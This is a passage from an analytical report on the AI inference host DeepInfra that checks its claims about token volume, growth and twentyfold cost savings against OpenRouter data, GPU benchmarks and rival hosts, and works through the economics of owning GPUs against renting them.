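| Google, all products | May 2026 | Over 3.2 quadrillion a month | × 12 ÷ 52 | 738 | 148 |
| Google, through its APIs | May 2026 | 19 billion a minute | × 10,080 | 192 | 38 |
| Google, internal developer tools | May 2026 | Over 3 trillion a day | × 7 | 21 | 4 |
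| OpenAI, through its API | Late 2025 | 8.6 trillion a day | × 7 | 60 | 12 |
| Together AI | September 2025 | 2 trillion a day | × 7 | 14 | 3 |
| Fireworks | Earlier in 2026 | 15 trillion a day | × 7 | 105 | 21 |
| Fireworks | July 2026 | Over 40 trillion a day | × 7 | 280 | 56 |
| OpenRouter, all hosts | About 1 May 2026 | 2.45 trillion a day | × 7 | 17 | 3 |
| OpenRouter, all hosts | 27 November 2026 | About 35 trillion a day | × 7 | 242 | 48 |

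Google's 3.2 quadrillion is the least useful comparison because it covers everything from paying developers to the AI summaries above search results. The API figure, which is closer to what DeepInfra does, is still 38 times DeepInfra's volume. Google's own programmers, using its internal AI tools, processed four times as many tokens as all of DeepInfra's customers combined. Pichai also said that "top companies" were each processing about a trillion tokens a day, so one such company used more than DeepInfra served in total.

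Fireworks and Together AI are better comparisons because, like DeepInfra, they run open-weight models for other businesses. Together AI was already handling nearly three times DeepInfra's volume eight months before DeepInfra's announcement. Measured by tokens, DeepInfra was therefore a small company in its field in May 2026.

Nobody publishes a total for the whole world. *Inference is Accelerating* (2026), investor research from Activant Capital, estimates that OpenRouter carries 5–10% of global token volume. This looks too high. The report puts Fireworks at 25 trillion tokens a day, about nine times OpenRouter's volume, so OpenRouter would handle about 2.8 trillion. Google's APIs alone processed 27 trillion a day in May. OpenRouter's volume is therefore about 5% of the combined traffic of Fireworks and Google's APIs, before adding OpenAI, Anthropic, the Chinese developers or Google's own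 products. DeepInfra's 0.71 trillion tokens a day was around half of one percent of what Fireworks and Google handled, including Google's own products.

### What goes into the count

DeepInfra did not say which tokens it was counting. A host can count fresh input, cached input and output, or leave out cached input. In the earlier example of an agent that makes 50 calls, including cached input makes the input total about 25 times as large.

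Vantage's data give some idea of how this works out in practice. For each of the nine models that made up nearly all of DeepInfra's OpenRouter traffic on 27 November, Vantage estimates how much was input and how much of the input came from the cache. Multiplying these out and adding them up gives:

| Kind of token | Trillions on 27 November | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 2.40 | 89% |
| Fresh input | 0.25 | 9% |
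| Output | 0.05 | 2% |

On a day when the router sent DeepInfra 2.70 trillion tokens, DeepInfra generated about 49 billion and ran prefill on about 250 billion more. For the rest, it mostly reused stored results.

If the five trillion tokens in May had the same mix, DeepInfra was generating about 90 billion tokens a week. The real figure was probably higher, because November's mix depended heavily on one model with an unusually high cache rate of 95.7%. The rate was 51% on one version of the older DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and zero on Mistral Nemo and Gemma 4, two models from Western developers. But this is a guess about May based on November data, and only DeepInfra could confirm it.

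A token count also doesn't reflect how much computation each model needs. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro activates 42 billion parameters for each token, according to DeepInfra, compared with 16 billion for each output token of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. A token from the first therefore takes roughly 2.6 times as much arithmetic as one from the second. A host whose customers moved from large models to small ones could report much faster token growth without buying more chips.

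### How much of it is useful

The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* called an earlier Google total "mostly window dressing" because token counts measure computing effort, which can rise a great deal without more people using AI or getting more from it. The article said the main cause of the rise was probably Google's move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. It cited an analysis in which Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 17 times as many tokens per request as the previous version. Google's total probably also included video, images and audio, though Google gave no breakdown.

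The criticism is weaker for DeepInfra. Google's search engine generates free summaries that users may never have wanted. DeepInfra's customers mostly pay by the token, so they have a reason to stop if the tokens are worthless to them. This gives some protection against padding, but only weak protection for heavily discounted cached input.

Paying customers can be wasteful too. Activant Capital uses the word "tokenmaxxing" for companies that run the most powerful model on as much text as it can process, with little regard for cost. Its most striking example is Meta, where employees used 73.7 trillion tokens in 30 days while an internal leaderboard ranked them by consumption. That is about 17 trillion a week, more than three times DeepInfra's total weekly volume in May. Employees presumably used some of those tokens just to raise their rank.

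Some of DeepInfra's own volume is also free. In November 2026 the company was offering 10 billion free tokens on Nvidia's Nemotron models to members of Nvidia's start-up programme, and 50 billion through its own programme, DeepStart. If a hundred start-ups each used the full 50 billion, they would use five trillion tokens in total. DeepInfra hasn't said how many start-ups take up these offers, or how many free tokens were used in May.

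### The growth claims

DeepInfra has published two multiples for its growth. At the Series A, on 22 April 2025, Kanapin wrote that volume had risen more than 8,000-fold since the seed stage. At the Series B, on 4 May 2026, Kanapin wrote that it had risen another 25-fold. Working backwards from five trillion:

5 trillion ÷ 25 = 200 billion tokens a week at the Series A

200 billion ÷ 8,000 = 25 million tokens a week at the seed stage

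The second result, 25 million tokens a week, is only about 41 tokens per second, a tenth of what the single workstation in vLLM's tests generated with 16 users. At the $1 per million tokens DeepInfra charged when it announced its seed round in November 2023, that traffic would have brought in $25 a week. The company is unlikely to have announced a funding round with so little traffic. However, Felicis dates its own seed investment to 2022, and a 2025 post by Kanapin mentions "the past two years" just before giving the multiple. The multiple more likely starts from early 2023 or before, when DeepInfra had hardly begun with language models. An 8,000-fold rise from then is believable, mostly because the starting volume was so small.

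The two multiples are reasonably consistent. If the first covers two years, volume doubled about every eight weeks. The second covers 377 days, during which volume doubled about every twelve weeks. One would expect slower growth from a much larger base.

These claims can be checked against a third, that revenue tripled between the beginning of 2026 and early May. If volume grew at a steady pace over the year, doubling about every twelve weeks, it grew 2.9-fold in that time, which roughly matches the claimed growth in revenue.

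A 25-fold rise in a year is fast, but others in the market were growing quickly too. Google's total rose about sevenfold in the year to May 2026. Baseten, a rival host, reported in *Announcing our Series F* that its volume had grown fortyfold in a year. OpenRouter's volume rose from one trillion tokens a day in February to more than three trillion in May, according to Sacra's *3T+ token/day Coinbase of the inference economy* (2026).

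### What OpenRouter's data confirm

All of these growth figures come from the companies themselves. OpenRouter offers a partial check on DeepInfra's figures because it counts the tokens it sends to each host, but its counts exclude traffic from customers who connect to DeepInfra directly.

| Date (2026) | DeepInfra's tokens that day | Share of the router | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 May | 0.11 trillion | 4.6% | 7th |
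| 1 July | 0.12 trillion | 2.6% | Not available |
| 26 August | 0.47–0.53 trillion | 2.9% | 11th |
| 7 October | 1.20 trillion | 5.2% | Not available |
| 16 October | 0.45 trillion | 2.5% | Not available |
| 27 November | 2.70 trillion | 7.8% | 3rd |

The 26 August figure is a range because Vantage first showed 527.7 billion tokens for DeepInfra that day and later showed 473.5 billion. Even these outside figures are therefore accurate only to within about 10%.

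Around the time of the round, OpenRouter had sent DeepInfra 2.9 trillion tokens over a month, or about 0.68 trillion a week, roughly a seventh of the five trillion. The rest would have come from direct customers. That split is plausible for a company that sells mainly to businesses, but no public data cover the direct customers' usage.

DeepInfra's traffic from OpenRouter hardly grew in the first two months after the announcement. It was 0.81 trillion tokens in the first week of July, while OpenRouter's total traffic had nearly doubled since May. But in the week from 21 to 27 November, OpenRouter sent DeepInfra 16.6 trillion tokens, over three times the weekly volume DeepInfra had reported for its entire business in May. Whatever its actual volume was in May, by November DeepInfra could clearly handle the volume it had reported, assuming its own count included cached input, as OpenRouter's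 does.

Most of the increase came from a version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which accounted for 2.27 trillion (84%) of DeepInfra's 2.70 trillion tokens on 27 November. The other models together accounted for 0.43 trillion, less than the router's total for DeepInfra on 26 August. Two other versions of DeepSeek's Flash models and Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash were among the next four models, each with under 5% of the tokens.

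A host can lose this kind of traffic as quickly as it gains it. Developers who use a router don't need to change their code when a request goes to a different host, so a price cut or a few hours of slow responses can move a lot of traffic. DeepInfra's daily token count rose from 0.42 trillion on 17 September to 1.02 trillion on the 18th. It reached 1.20 trillion on 7 October and had fallen by more than 60% nine days later. In November it rose from 1.41 trillion to 2.50 trillion in two days, then fell to 1.58 trillion two days later.

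Other hosts' traffic swung more sharply. Over the week to 27 November, Vantage recorded that Tencent's traffic fell 81%, that of DeepSeek's own service more than tripled, and two smaller hosts, StepFun and AtlasCloud, lost practically all of theirs. The host Wafer went from 29 billion tokens on 26 August to 1.88 trillion on 27 November, when it ranked fourth. DeepInfra's count and share imply that the router's total fell from about 48 trillion tokens on 20 November to 35 trillion a week later. DeepInfra's share therefore doubled that week, from 3.8% to 7.8%, though its own tokens rose by a little under half.

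The ranking also depends on the period measured. In the list from around 1 May, DeepInfra was seventh by tokens in a day and twelfth by tokens in a month. A single day's rank, including third place, is therefore a poor guide to where a company stands.

The router's totals also include a lot of use that nobody paid for. On 26 August, Vantage estimated zero billing for hosts that together handled more than a quarter of the tokens. The largest of these, labelled only "Stealth", handled 4.00 trillion.

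### How the rivals' services differ

DeepInfra's third place on OpenRouter doesn't make it the third-largest inference company, because a router can only send requests to shared endpoints, where a host runs one or more copies of a public model for anyone with an account to use. Shared endpoints are DeepInfra's main product, but its larger rivals earn most of their revenue in other ways.

The clearest case is Fireworks, which had 50 billion tokens on OpenRouter on 26 August, less than a tenth of DeepInfra's count. A month earlier it had reported more than 40 trillion a day across its whole business, so only about a thousandth of its traffic went through OpenRouter. Fireworks says that over 95% of its tokens come from models it has specialised on a customer's own data, such as the coding models of Cursor, which makes a programming tool. Because each of these models belongs to one customer,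 a router has no competing hosts to choose from.

It may be fairer to compare DeepInfra's total volume with Fireworks' volume from unmodified models alone. If those models made up 5% of Fireworks' volume, they accounted for about 2 trillion tokens a day in July, nearly three times DeepInfra's total in May. That gap is far smaller than the 56-fold difference in the headline figures. Sacra found that the two companies charge almost the same for the same leading models, so they have to compete on consistent speed, tools and the trust of large companies.

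Baseten also concentrates on customised models. Dina (2026) reported in *Baseten raises $1.5bn at up to $13bn for AI inference* that the company rents capacity from around 20 cloud providers and adds its own software so that customers can adapt models to their data and run them. Sacra describes Baseten as moving towards software companies that want to sell a model API under their own name.

Modal sells a broader product, which it describes as a platform for AI work rather than a "single-purpose GPU cloud" (Modal, 2026). It too rents its machines. Seetharaman reported for Reuters that 13 cloud companies supply it, up from five the year before.

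Runpod rents GPUs to developers, who decide what to run on them. Because it sells computing power, it has little reason to count tokens, and a comparison of token volumes would leave out its business. DeepInfra competes with Runpod when it rents out its B300s. Gimlet Labs, which uses a mix of chips, competes with DeepInfra on the underlying hardware.

### Capital

Several of these companies raised far more money in 2026 than DeepInfra did. Baseten raised $3 billion at a $30 billion valuation at the start of December (Webrazzi, *Baseten, 30 milyar dolar değerleme üzerinden 3 milyar dolar yatırım aldı*, 2026). *Baseten Raises $3 Billion at $30 Billion Valuation* (Faisal, 2026) traces its earlier rounds. In October, Modal raised $750 million in a round led by the venture firm Accel (Bernhardsson, *Modal crosses $1B in Annualized Run Rate and raises $750M Series D*, 2026), at a valuation of $15.75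 billion (Deutscher, *AI cloud startup Modal raises $750M at $15.75B valuation*, 2026).

| Company | Raised in 2026 | Valuation | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseten | $300 million (January) | $5 billion | Hosting for customised models |
| | $1.5 billion (June) | $11 billion and $13 billion | |
| | $3 billion (December) | $26 billion and $30 billion | |
| Fireworks | $1.505 billion (July) | $17.5 billion | Customised models |
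| Modal | $355 million (May) | $2.5 billion and $4.65 billion | Platform for AI applications |
| | $750 million (October) | $15.75 billion | |
| DeepInfra | $107 million (May) | Not disclosed | Shared endpoints |
| Runpod | $100 million (June) | $1 billion | Rented GPUs |

Baseten raised $4.8 billion over the year, 45 times DeepInfra's Series B. Fireworks raised 14 times as much in one round. Only Runpod's round was close in size to DeepInfra's. Runpod was worth about $100 million in 2024, according to Dina, and said it had turned down buyout offers of more than $500 million.

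Three of the rounds have two valuations because investors in the same round paid different prices. Dina noted that several AI start-ups had lately used this structure to raise the valuation they publicize. In Modal's May round, the first group bought at a $2.5 billion valuation. Seetharaman reported that more investors then came forward, and Modal sold to them at $4.65 billion. The first group got nearly twice as large a stake per dollar as the second, but Modal put the higher valuation in the heading of its announcement. Baseten's $30 billion is also the highest price in its round, and some investors paid 13% less.

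The sums aren't quite comparable, because DeepInfra buys its own GPUs while Baseten and Modal rent theirs and can pay as they go. DeepInfra therefore needs more capital up front, yet it has raised a small fraction of what the other two have.

Nvidia invested in DeepInfra's Series B, but it also took part in Fireworks' July round and Baseten's December round. Its investment in DeepInfra is therefore not a sign that it expects the company to beat these larger rivals.

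## Did the cost of a token fall twentyfold?

DeepInfra has raised much less money than most of its rivals, so it depends more on producing tokens cheaply. In its Series B press release, it credited Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, run with Nvidia's Dynamo software, with "unlocking 20x improvements in inference cost efficiency". In a blog post the same day, Kanapin wrote "up to 20x" and called Vera Rubin "upcoming".

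"Up to 20x" could be true if a single model on a single setup got that much cheaper. The press release implies more, that a token now costs DeepInfra a twentieth of what it used to. If some of the gain depended on upcoming chips, DeepInfra didn't have that part yet. Neither text gives a baseline, so readers can't tell which older chip, model or year the company was comparing with, or how fast the replies were.

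Vera Rubin almost certainly did not lower the cost of the tokens DeepInfra was selling in May. CoreWeave, a large GPU cloud, published the first measured results for the chip in July, from a pre-production rack. In November Nvidia announced that its Vera Rubin NVL72 racks had shipped, and Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, put the first quarter of sales at $20 billion. But there is no public sign that DeepInfra was serving customers from Rubin GPUs by early December. The closest evidence is a remark in Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Aims Vera Rubin at Agentic Post-Training With Proven CoreWeave Results* that DeepInfra had completed internal testing, but the passage compares main processors, so DeepInfra was probably testing the Vera CPU that accompanies the Rubin GPU.

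### Latitude's four-fifths short

Only one production case gives figures for DeepInfra's savings. Latitude makes *AI Dungeon*, a text adventure game that calls a language model every time a player makes a move. According to Nvidia's *Leading Inference Providers Achieve Lowest Token Cost With Open Source Models*, DeepInfra served Latitude a large mixture-of-experts model at 20 cents per million tokens on Hopper chips. Moving to Blackwell chips halved the cost to 10 cents, and converting the model to the four-bit NVFP4 format halved it again to 5 cents, a fourfold reduction overall.

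Nvidia, which sells the chips, published the case without naming the model or saying how fast the replies were or how busy the GPUs were. It also didn't say whether "cost" meant what DeepInfra spent to produce the tokens or what Latitude paid for them. Round figures like 20, 10 and 5 look more like prices. If they are, some of the fall could reflect a smaller margin for DeepInfra.

The same post covers three more companies, and the comparisons differ:

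| Customer | Host | Reported gain | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sully.ai | Baseten | 10 times lower cost | Closed models |
| Decagon | Together AI | 6 times lower cost per query | Closed models |
| Latitude | DeepInfra | 4 times lower cost per token | The same model on Hopper |
| Sentient | Fireworks | 25–50% better cost efficiency | Hopper |

In its introduction, Nvidia promises savings of up to tenfold over Hopper, but its example of a tenfold saving, Sully.ai, had switched from a closed model to open-weight ones such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Baseten had measured up to 2.5 times as much throughput per dollar on Blackwell as on Hopper. If Sully.ai got the full 2.5-fold gain, the remaining factor of four came from switching models.

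The customer does save money, but that saving isn't a fall in the cost of producing a token. The price of a closed model includes its owner's profit, and the replacement may be a smaller or weaker model. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Shows Blackwell Slashing AI Inference Costs By 10X With Open Models* judged gpt-oss-120b good enough for some work but not competitive with the best closed models. VentureBeat also distinguished the effect of switching models from the effects of the hardware and the number format. DeepInfra has always hosted open-weight models, so a switch from closed models can't have lowered its own costs.

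### How InferenceX works out a cost

The best public evidence on hardware comes from InferenceX, an open-source benchmark run by the research firm SemiAnalysis. It started in October 2025 as InferenceMAX. SemiAnalysis runs popular open-weight models on about a thousand GPUs, using the same free engines that many hosts use, and repeats the tests as the software changes. For each chip it varies the number of simultaneous users and records two speeds: the tokens each user gets per second, and the tokens each GPU produces per second for everyone. The cost then follows from a division:

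cost per million tokens = hourly cost of one GPU × 1,000,000 ÷ (tokens per second per GPU × 3,600)

SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 744B · Chip Comparison*, for example, reports that a B200 produces 8,517 tokens per second, or 30.7 million an hour, when each user gets 98 per second. Another page of the benchmark, *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar*, estimates that a B200 costs $1.73 an hour to own and run, so a million tokens cost 5.6 cents.

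The hourly figure is for chips owned by a hyperscaler, one of the very large cloud companies. DeepInfra probably pays more, which would raise the cost of a token but have little effect on the cost ratio between chips. SemiAnalysis puts the hourly cost of a B300 at 1.9 times that of an H100, and DeepInfra charges 2.0 times as much to rent out a B300 as an H100.

The benchmark also assumes that GPUs are always busy. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) warns that its costs leave out downtime and idle capacity. Its tests used random text, often 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, and did not reuse cached prompts. In August 2026 SemiAnalysis added a more realistic test called AgentX. It replays coding sessions that SemiAnalysis recorded from its own use of Claude Code, with the long prompts, pauses and heavy cache reuse of real agents (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026, *AgentX*).

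### Gains from software alone

A twentyfold figure also appears in a chart that Nvidia published in June 2026. The chart's baseline is a Blackwell GPU without four of the techniques described earlier: separate machines for prefill and decode, experts spread over many GPUs, NVFP4, and multi-token prediction. Adding all four multiplies the tokens per GPU by up to 20. The chip is the same throughout, so if its hourly cost doesn't change, the cost per token falls to as little as a twentieth of what it was.

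This is the closest public match to DeepInfra's claim, since it involves Blackwell, Dynamo and a twentyfold figure, but it came out a month after the claim and doesn't involve Vera Rubin. One can also reach twenty by multiplying Latitude's twofold gain from hardware by the tenfold gain Nvidia has promised for Rubin over Blackwell. DeepInfra hasn't said how it calculated its figure.

The chart also uses a very weak baseline. A host that already used NVFP4 and multi-token prediction would gain much less from the full set. In one comparison by Patel and colleagues, multi-token prediction alone cut the cost of DeepSeek-R1 from $0.251 to $0.057 per million tokens.

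Nvidia's June post also reported that software had cut the cost of running DeepSeek V4 to as little as a fifth in about a month. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Says Blackwell Software Optimizations Cut DeepSeek V4 Token Costs* gives the estimated cost on a GB300 NVL72 rack as about $0.30 per million tokens at first and $0.06 afterwards.

Engineers had barely begun tuning the software at the start of the month. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) tracks the model from its release in late April. On B200s running vLLM at 50 tokens per second for each user, output per megawatt rose about 1.7-fold by 5 June. On AMD's MI355X, throughput rose more than a hundredfold in about a month, but it started at only one or two tokens per second for each user, so the increase doesn't show that AMD's chips became a hundred times more economical.

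Older combinations of chip and model have little left to gain from software tuning. Patel and colleagues found no change in performance over four months for DeepSeek-R1 on a single server of H200s, where it was already close to its theoretical peak. A host's costs fall quickly after each new model is released, but these savings don't compound from one model to the next, because each new model starts with untuned software.

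### The ratio depends on the speed

Comparisons between chip generations give ratios from 1.5 to 65. The table below lists the main ones. Patel and colleagues measured the first two rows, Quilici and colleagues measured the third, and the fourth is Nvidia's own interpretation of AgentX. For the next three, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) combined CoreWeave's results with their own cost estimates in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*. The last row comes from Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*.

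| Newer chip | Older chip | Model | Tokens per second for each user | Times cheaper per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell racks | H100 (Hopper) | DeepSeek-R1 | 40 | 9.7 |
| Blackwell racks | H100 | DeepSeek-R1 | 116 | 65 |
| B300 (Blackwell) | H100 | Qwen3.5, agent sessions | Not stated | 12 |
| GB300 rack (Blackwell) | H200 (Hopper) | DeepSeek V4 Pro, agent sessions | Best case | 10 |
| Vera Rubin rack | GB200 rack (Blackwell) | DeepSeek-R1 | Up to 100 | About 1.5 |
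| Vera Rubin rack | GB200 rack | DeepSeek-R1 | 200 | 3 |
| Vera Rubin rack | GB300 rack | DeepSeek-R1 | 300 | 5 |
| Vera Rubin rack | GB300 rack | DeepSeek V4 Pro, agent sessions | Best case | 35 |

The ratio rises with speed because fast replies require small batches. In one configuration in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each GPU's output from 5,900 to 200. An older chip's output drops this steeply at lower speeds. At 116 tokens per second, an H100 can serve so few users that its cost per token rises sharply, which makes almost any newer chip look much better by comparison. A sensible host wouldn't sell such a fast service on H100s.

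Ordinary services are slower. Patel and colleagues found that a mid-range host of DeepSeek-R1 on OpenRouter gave each user about 35 tokens per second. The row for 40 tokens per second is therefore the most relevant to a company like DeepInfra, and it shows a gain of just under tenfold. Part of that gain appears to come from the number format, since the Blackwell racks ran the model in four bits and the H100s in eight.

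Those results are for racks of 72 linked GPUs. DeepInfra rents out B300s, which come in servers of eight, and it may not own any racks. This may matter less than it seems, because servers can be cheaper per token at some speeds. At 60 tokens per second for each user, a GPU in a GB200 rack produces nearly three times as many tokens as a B200 in a server, but it also costs more. At 35 tokens per second, with multi-token prediction on, B200s were the cheapest option. Servers can also be cheaper at high speeds. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* lists DeepSeek V4 Pro at $1.41 per million tokens on B300s and $2.10 on a GB300 rack when each user gets 200 tokens per second.

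A different benchmark, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures how many agents a megawatt of power can support. Vaughan (2026), in *AA-AgentPerf and the Infrastructure Bottleneck*, reports 2,594 for the H200, 21,053 for the B300 server and 61,354 for the GB300 rack. Per megawatt, the B300 server supports about 8 times as many agents as the H200, and the GB300 rack about 24 times as many. Electricity is only part of a host's costs, so these ratios don't measure the difference in cost per agent.

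The newer chips may save hardly any money when a model has few users. Quilici and colleagues found that H200s running DeepSeek V4 at low load were competitive per dollar with B200s. The less popular models in DeepInfra's catalogue may run at similarly low load.

Even a fair test can overstate how much the hardware contributes. Kimi K3 runs badly on Hopper partly because engineers haven't written the code it needs to run well there. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* describes this kind of gap between chip generations as partly a gap in "engineering attention".

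### What Vera Rubin adds

CoreWeave advertised ten times more tokens per megawatt from Vera Rubin than from Blackwell. Ibarra and colleagues attributed most of that gain to the baseline, a GB200 rack running software from 2025. Rubin's advantage was much smaller when the same rack ran July 2026 software. They also estimated that a Rubin GPU costs $3.57 an hour to own and run, nearly twice the $1.84 for a GB200. At the speeds most hosts offer, a token therefore costs about a third less on Rubin than on a GB200. SemiAnalysis hadn't verified CoreWeave's measurements, which probably understate the chip's performance because they came from an early sample with immature software.

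Nvidia's 35-fold figure should be treated with more caution because Nvidia made the measurement itself and SemiAnalysis had yet to review it. The related claim of 30 times more throughput per megawatt applies at 160 tokens per second for each user. In SemiAnalysis's cost list, no Blackwell system reaches 200 tokens per second on this agent workload, so the GB300 may be near its limit at 160, much as the H100 was at 116. Rubin's advantage in Nvidia's figures is larger in dollars than in power, while Ibarra and colleagues found the reverse. Nvidia's two figures are maximums and may come from different speeds.

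### AMD's chips

DeepInfra's claim concerns Nvidia's chips, but AMD's offer some of the same savings. On GLM 5.3, Nvidia's B200 and AMD's MI355X cost almost the same per token at 98 tokens per second per user. The B200 was 14% cheaper at 151, and the MI355X was slightly cheaper at 203. But on DeepSeek V4 Pro with agent sessions, Nvidia's GB300 rack cost about an eighth as much per token as the MI355X.

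Signal65's *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA HGX B200* (2026) found that the AMD chip produced 1.4 to 2.2 times as many tokens per dollar on three models. Most of that advantage came from rental prices, which were $4.71 an hour for the MI355X and $7.80 for the B200. The advantage would be smaller for a company that buys its GPUs, as DeepInfra does. SemiAnalysis's figures imply ownership costs of about $1.50 an hour for the MI355X and $1.73 for the B200, which would reduce AMD's advantage to about 1.5 times on two of the models and eliminate it on Kimi K2.6.

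### Cheaper tokens or a different mix

The average cost of a token can also fall when customers send different requests. In the AgentX results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a million tokens cost between $0.006 and $0.016 on a GB300 rack, far below the $0.06 in Nvidia's June chart. The software had improved in between, but much of the difference probably comes from the agents' heavy use of cached input.

DeepInfra estimated in May that nearly 30% of its weekly tokens came from agents such as OpenClaw. If that share had been growing, its cost per token would have fallen even with the same chips and software. That drop would not have benefited a customer who sends fresh prompts.

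### Which factor fits

A host that moved from well-tuned Hopper to well-tuned Blackwell chips could plausibly have cut its cost per token about tenfold for a popular mixture-of-experts model at ordinary speeds. The reduction in DeepInfra's only published case is less than half that. Multiplying the 9.7 for DeepSeek-R1 by Rubin's 1.5 gives about 15, so even Rubin, the next generation, wouldn't reach twenty at those speeds, at least with its early software.

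A cost reduction of twentyfold or more is credible if the service is fast enough to push Hopper to its limit, somewhere between 40 and 116 tokens per second for DeepSeek-R1, or if the baseline lacks the main software techniques. Kanapin's "up to 20x" is therefore defensible, but nothing DeepInfra has published supports the press release's unqualified "20x" for its costs across the business.

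## What does DeepInfra gain and risk by owning its hardware?

Any host that can get newer chips can produce cheaper tokens, but DeepInfra claims a further saving from owning its GPUs. In its Series B press release, it said that owning the machines in its eight US data centres gave it "structurally lower costs per token and more predictable latency" than clouds that depend on spot or rented capacity. Latency is the delay a user experiences, and spot capacity is spare computing power that a cloud company sells cheaply and can take back at short notice.

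DeepInfra's latency claim is fair when compared with spot capacity, because a host can lose a spot machine when traffic is high. It is weaker when compared with an ordinary lease, which gives the tenant the same dedicated servers for a year or more. The comparison in the press release was also partly with hyperscalers, which own most of their hardware. It fits Baseten and Modal better, because both rent from many cloud companies. The cost claim depends on what a GPU costs to own, how heavily it is used and what renting one would cost.

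### Its own machines, probably in rented buildings

DeepInfra has announced one new site since May, a Toronto data centre whose opening it announced on 8 July. StorageReview's *DeepInfra Opens 1.7MW Toronto Data Center With 1,000+ NVIDIA B300 GPUs* describes it as the company's ninth data centre and its first outside the United States. The site has about 1.7 kilowatts of power per GPU, including power for the rest of the server and the cooling. The cluster doesn't seem to have been running yet when the opening was announced. According to StorageNewsletter's *DeepInfra Expands AI Inference Capacity with First International Data Center in Toronto* (2026), DeepInfra was considering more foreign sites. In late November its homepage still described its data centres as "US-based", so either the page was out of date or Toronto was not yet in service.

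The homepage also has the slogan "Our Hardware. Our Data Centers.", but in the text below it the company claims to own only the GPUs. DeepInfra probably rents the space, though it hasn't said who owns any of the nine buildings. When customers buy their own clusters, it picks an existing colocation facility, where the operator supplies power, cooling and security and tenants bring their own machines. Toronto's 1.7 megawatts would also be very little for a whole modern data centre.

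### What an owned GPU costs per hour

DeepInfra doesn't publish what it pays for servers, but its price for running a customer's cluster allows an estimate. In DeepInfra's *DeepCluster*, the company quotes $2.99 per B300 per hour over three years, or $1.98 over five. Both prices cover the hardware, the data centre, power and a management fee. If the customer pays off the same hardware in each case, at the same running cost, then:

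hardware ÷ 26,280 hours + running cost = $2.99

hardware ÷ 43,800 hours + running cost = $1.98

Each GPU works out to about $66,000 of hardware and $0.47 an hour to run. An eight-GPU server would cost around $530,000, including its share of the network.

This is in line with a figure from Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who said in October that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs about $50 billion (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Adding It Up*). At 1.7 kilowatts per GPU, that is $85,000 for each one, presumably including buildings. DeepInfra was still quoting the $1.98 price in late November, but it may not reflect what servers now cost. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found that manufacturers raised AI server prices in early 2026 by much more than their component costs rose.

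The estimate leaves out interest and idle time. With both included:

cost per busy GPU-hour = (yearly payment ÷ 8,760 + hourly running cost) ÷ utilisation

yearly payment = purchase price × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Utilisation is the share of hours the GPU spends on paid work, r is the yearly cost of capital, and n is the GPU's useful life in years. The formula assumes the GPU is worth nothing after n years.

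The cost of capital varies a lot between companies. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) compares a firm that borrows at 7% with one that borrows at 15% to buy the same chips. CoreWeave pays around 7% on most of its debt because customers with high credit ratings have signed contracts for the capacity, but buyers of its ordinary bonds now want 15% to 16%. DeepInfra's pay-as-you-go customers can leave at any time, so a lender would probably charge it closer to 15% than 7%, and venture investors expect an even higher return.

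The table applies the formula to a B300 at two hourly rents. Owning becomes cheaper than renting by the hour once utilisation exceeds the hourly cost of owning at full use, divided by the hourly rent. The first rent is the $5.89 that DeepInfra charges, and the second is a market estimate for 28 November from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

| Useful life | Cost of capital | Cost per hour at full use | Break-even at $5.89 | Break-even at $10.85 |
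|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 7% | $2.31 | 39% | 21% |
| 5 years | 15% | $2.72 | 46% | 25% |
| 3 years | 7% | $3.34 | 57% | 31% |
| 3 years | 15% | $3.77 | 64% | 35% |

Against hourly rents, then, an owner can leave its GPUs idle for a third of the time and still come out ahead, even on the worst assumptions here. But few large hosts rent by the hour. Cape Fear Advisors collected rents per megawatt from company disclosures, and the longer the tenant commits, the lower they are. At DeepInfra's 1.7 kilowatts per GPU, they convert roughly as follows:

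| Length of contract | Rent per megawatt per year | Rent per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 months | About $40 million | $7.80 |
| 3 years | Over $20 million | Over $3.90 |
| 5 years | $9.7–18.7 million | $1.90–3.60 |

These contracts cover much larger clusters than DeepInfra's, and their megawatt figures may not all be measured the same way. Still, a five-year lease appears to cost about as much as owning. Most of the saving that DeepInfra attributes to ownership comes from committing to a machine for years, which a company can also do by leasing.

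Bizety's *The Great GPU Cascade* lists Fireworks, Together AI and Baseten among the hosts that often lease from neoclouds, newer cloud companies that specialise in GPUs. If Fireworks signs a five-year lease, it can roughly match an owner's costs, but like an owner, it has to pay for idle machines. Shorter leases cost more but let it leave sooner.

### Rents fell for two years, then rose

A one-year contract for an H100 cost $2.65 to $3.30 an hour in the second half of 2023 and $1.45 to $1.95 by October 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. Then agents and open-weight models brought a surge in demand. By April 2026, just before DeepInfra announced its round, the price had risen to between $2.10 and $2.70, and on-demand H100s had been sold out since February.

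Blackwell rental prices rose further after the round. From May to November, B200 prices rose 28% on the spot market, 22% for 12-month contracts and 14% for 24-month contracts, according to figures from the data firm Silicon Data in TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*.

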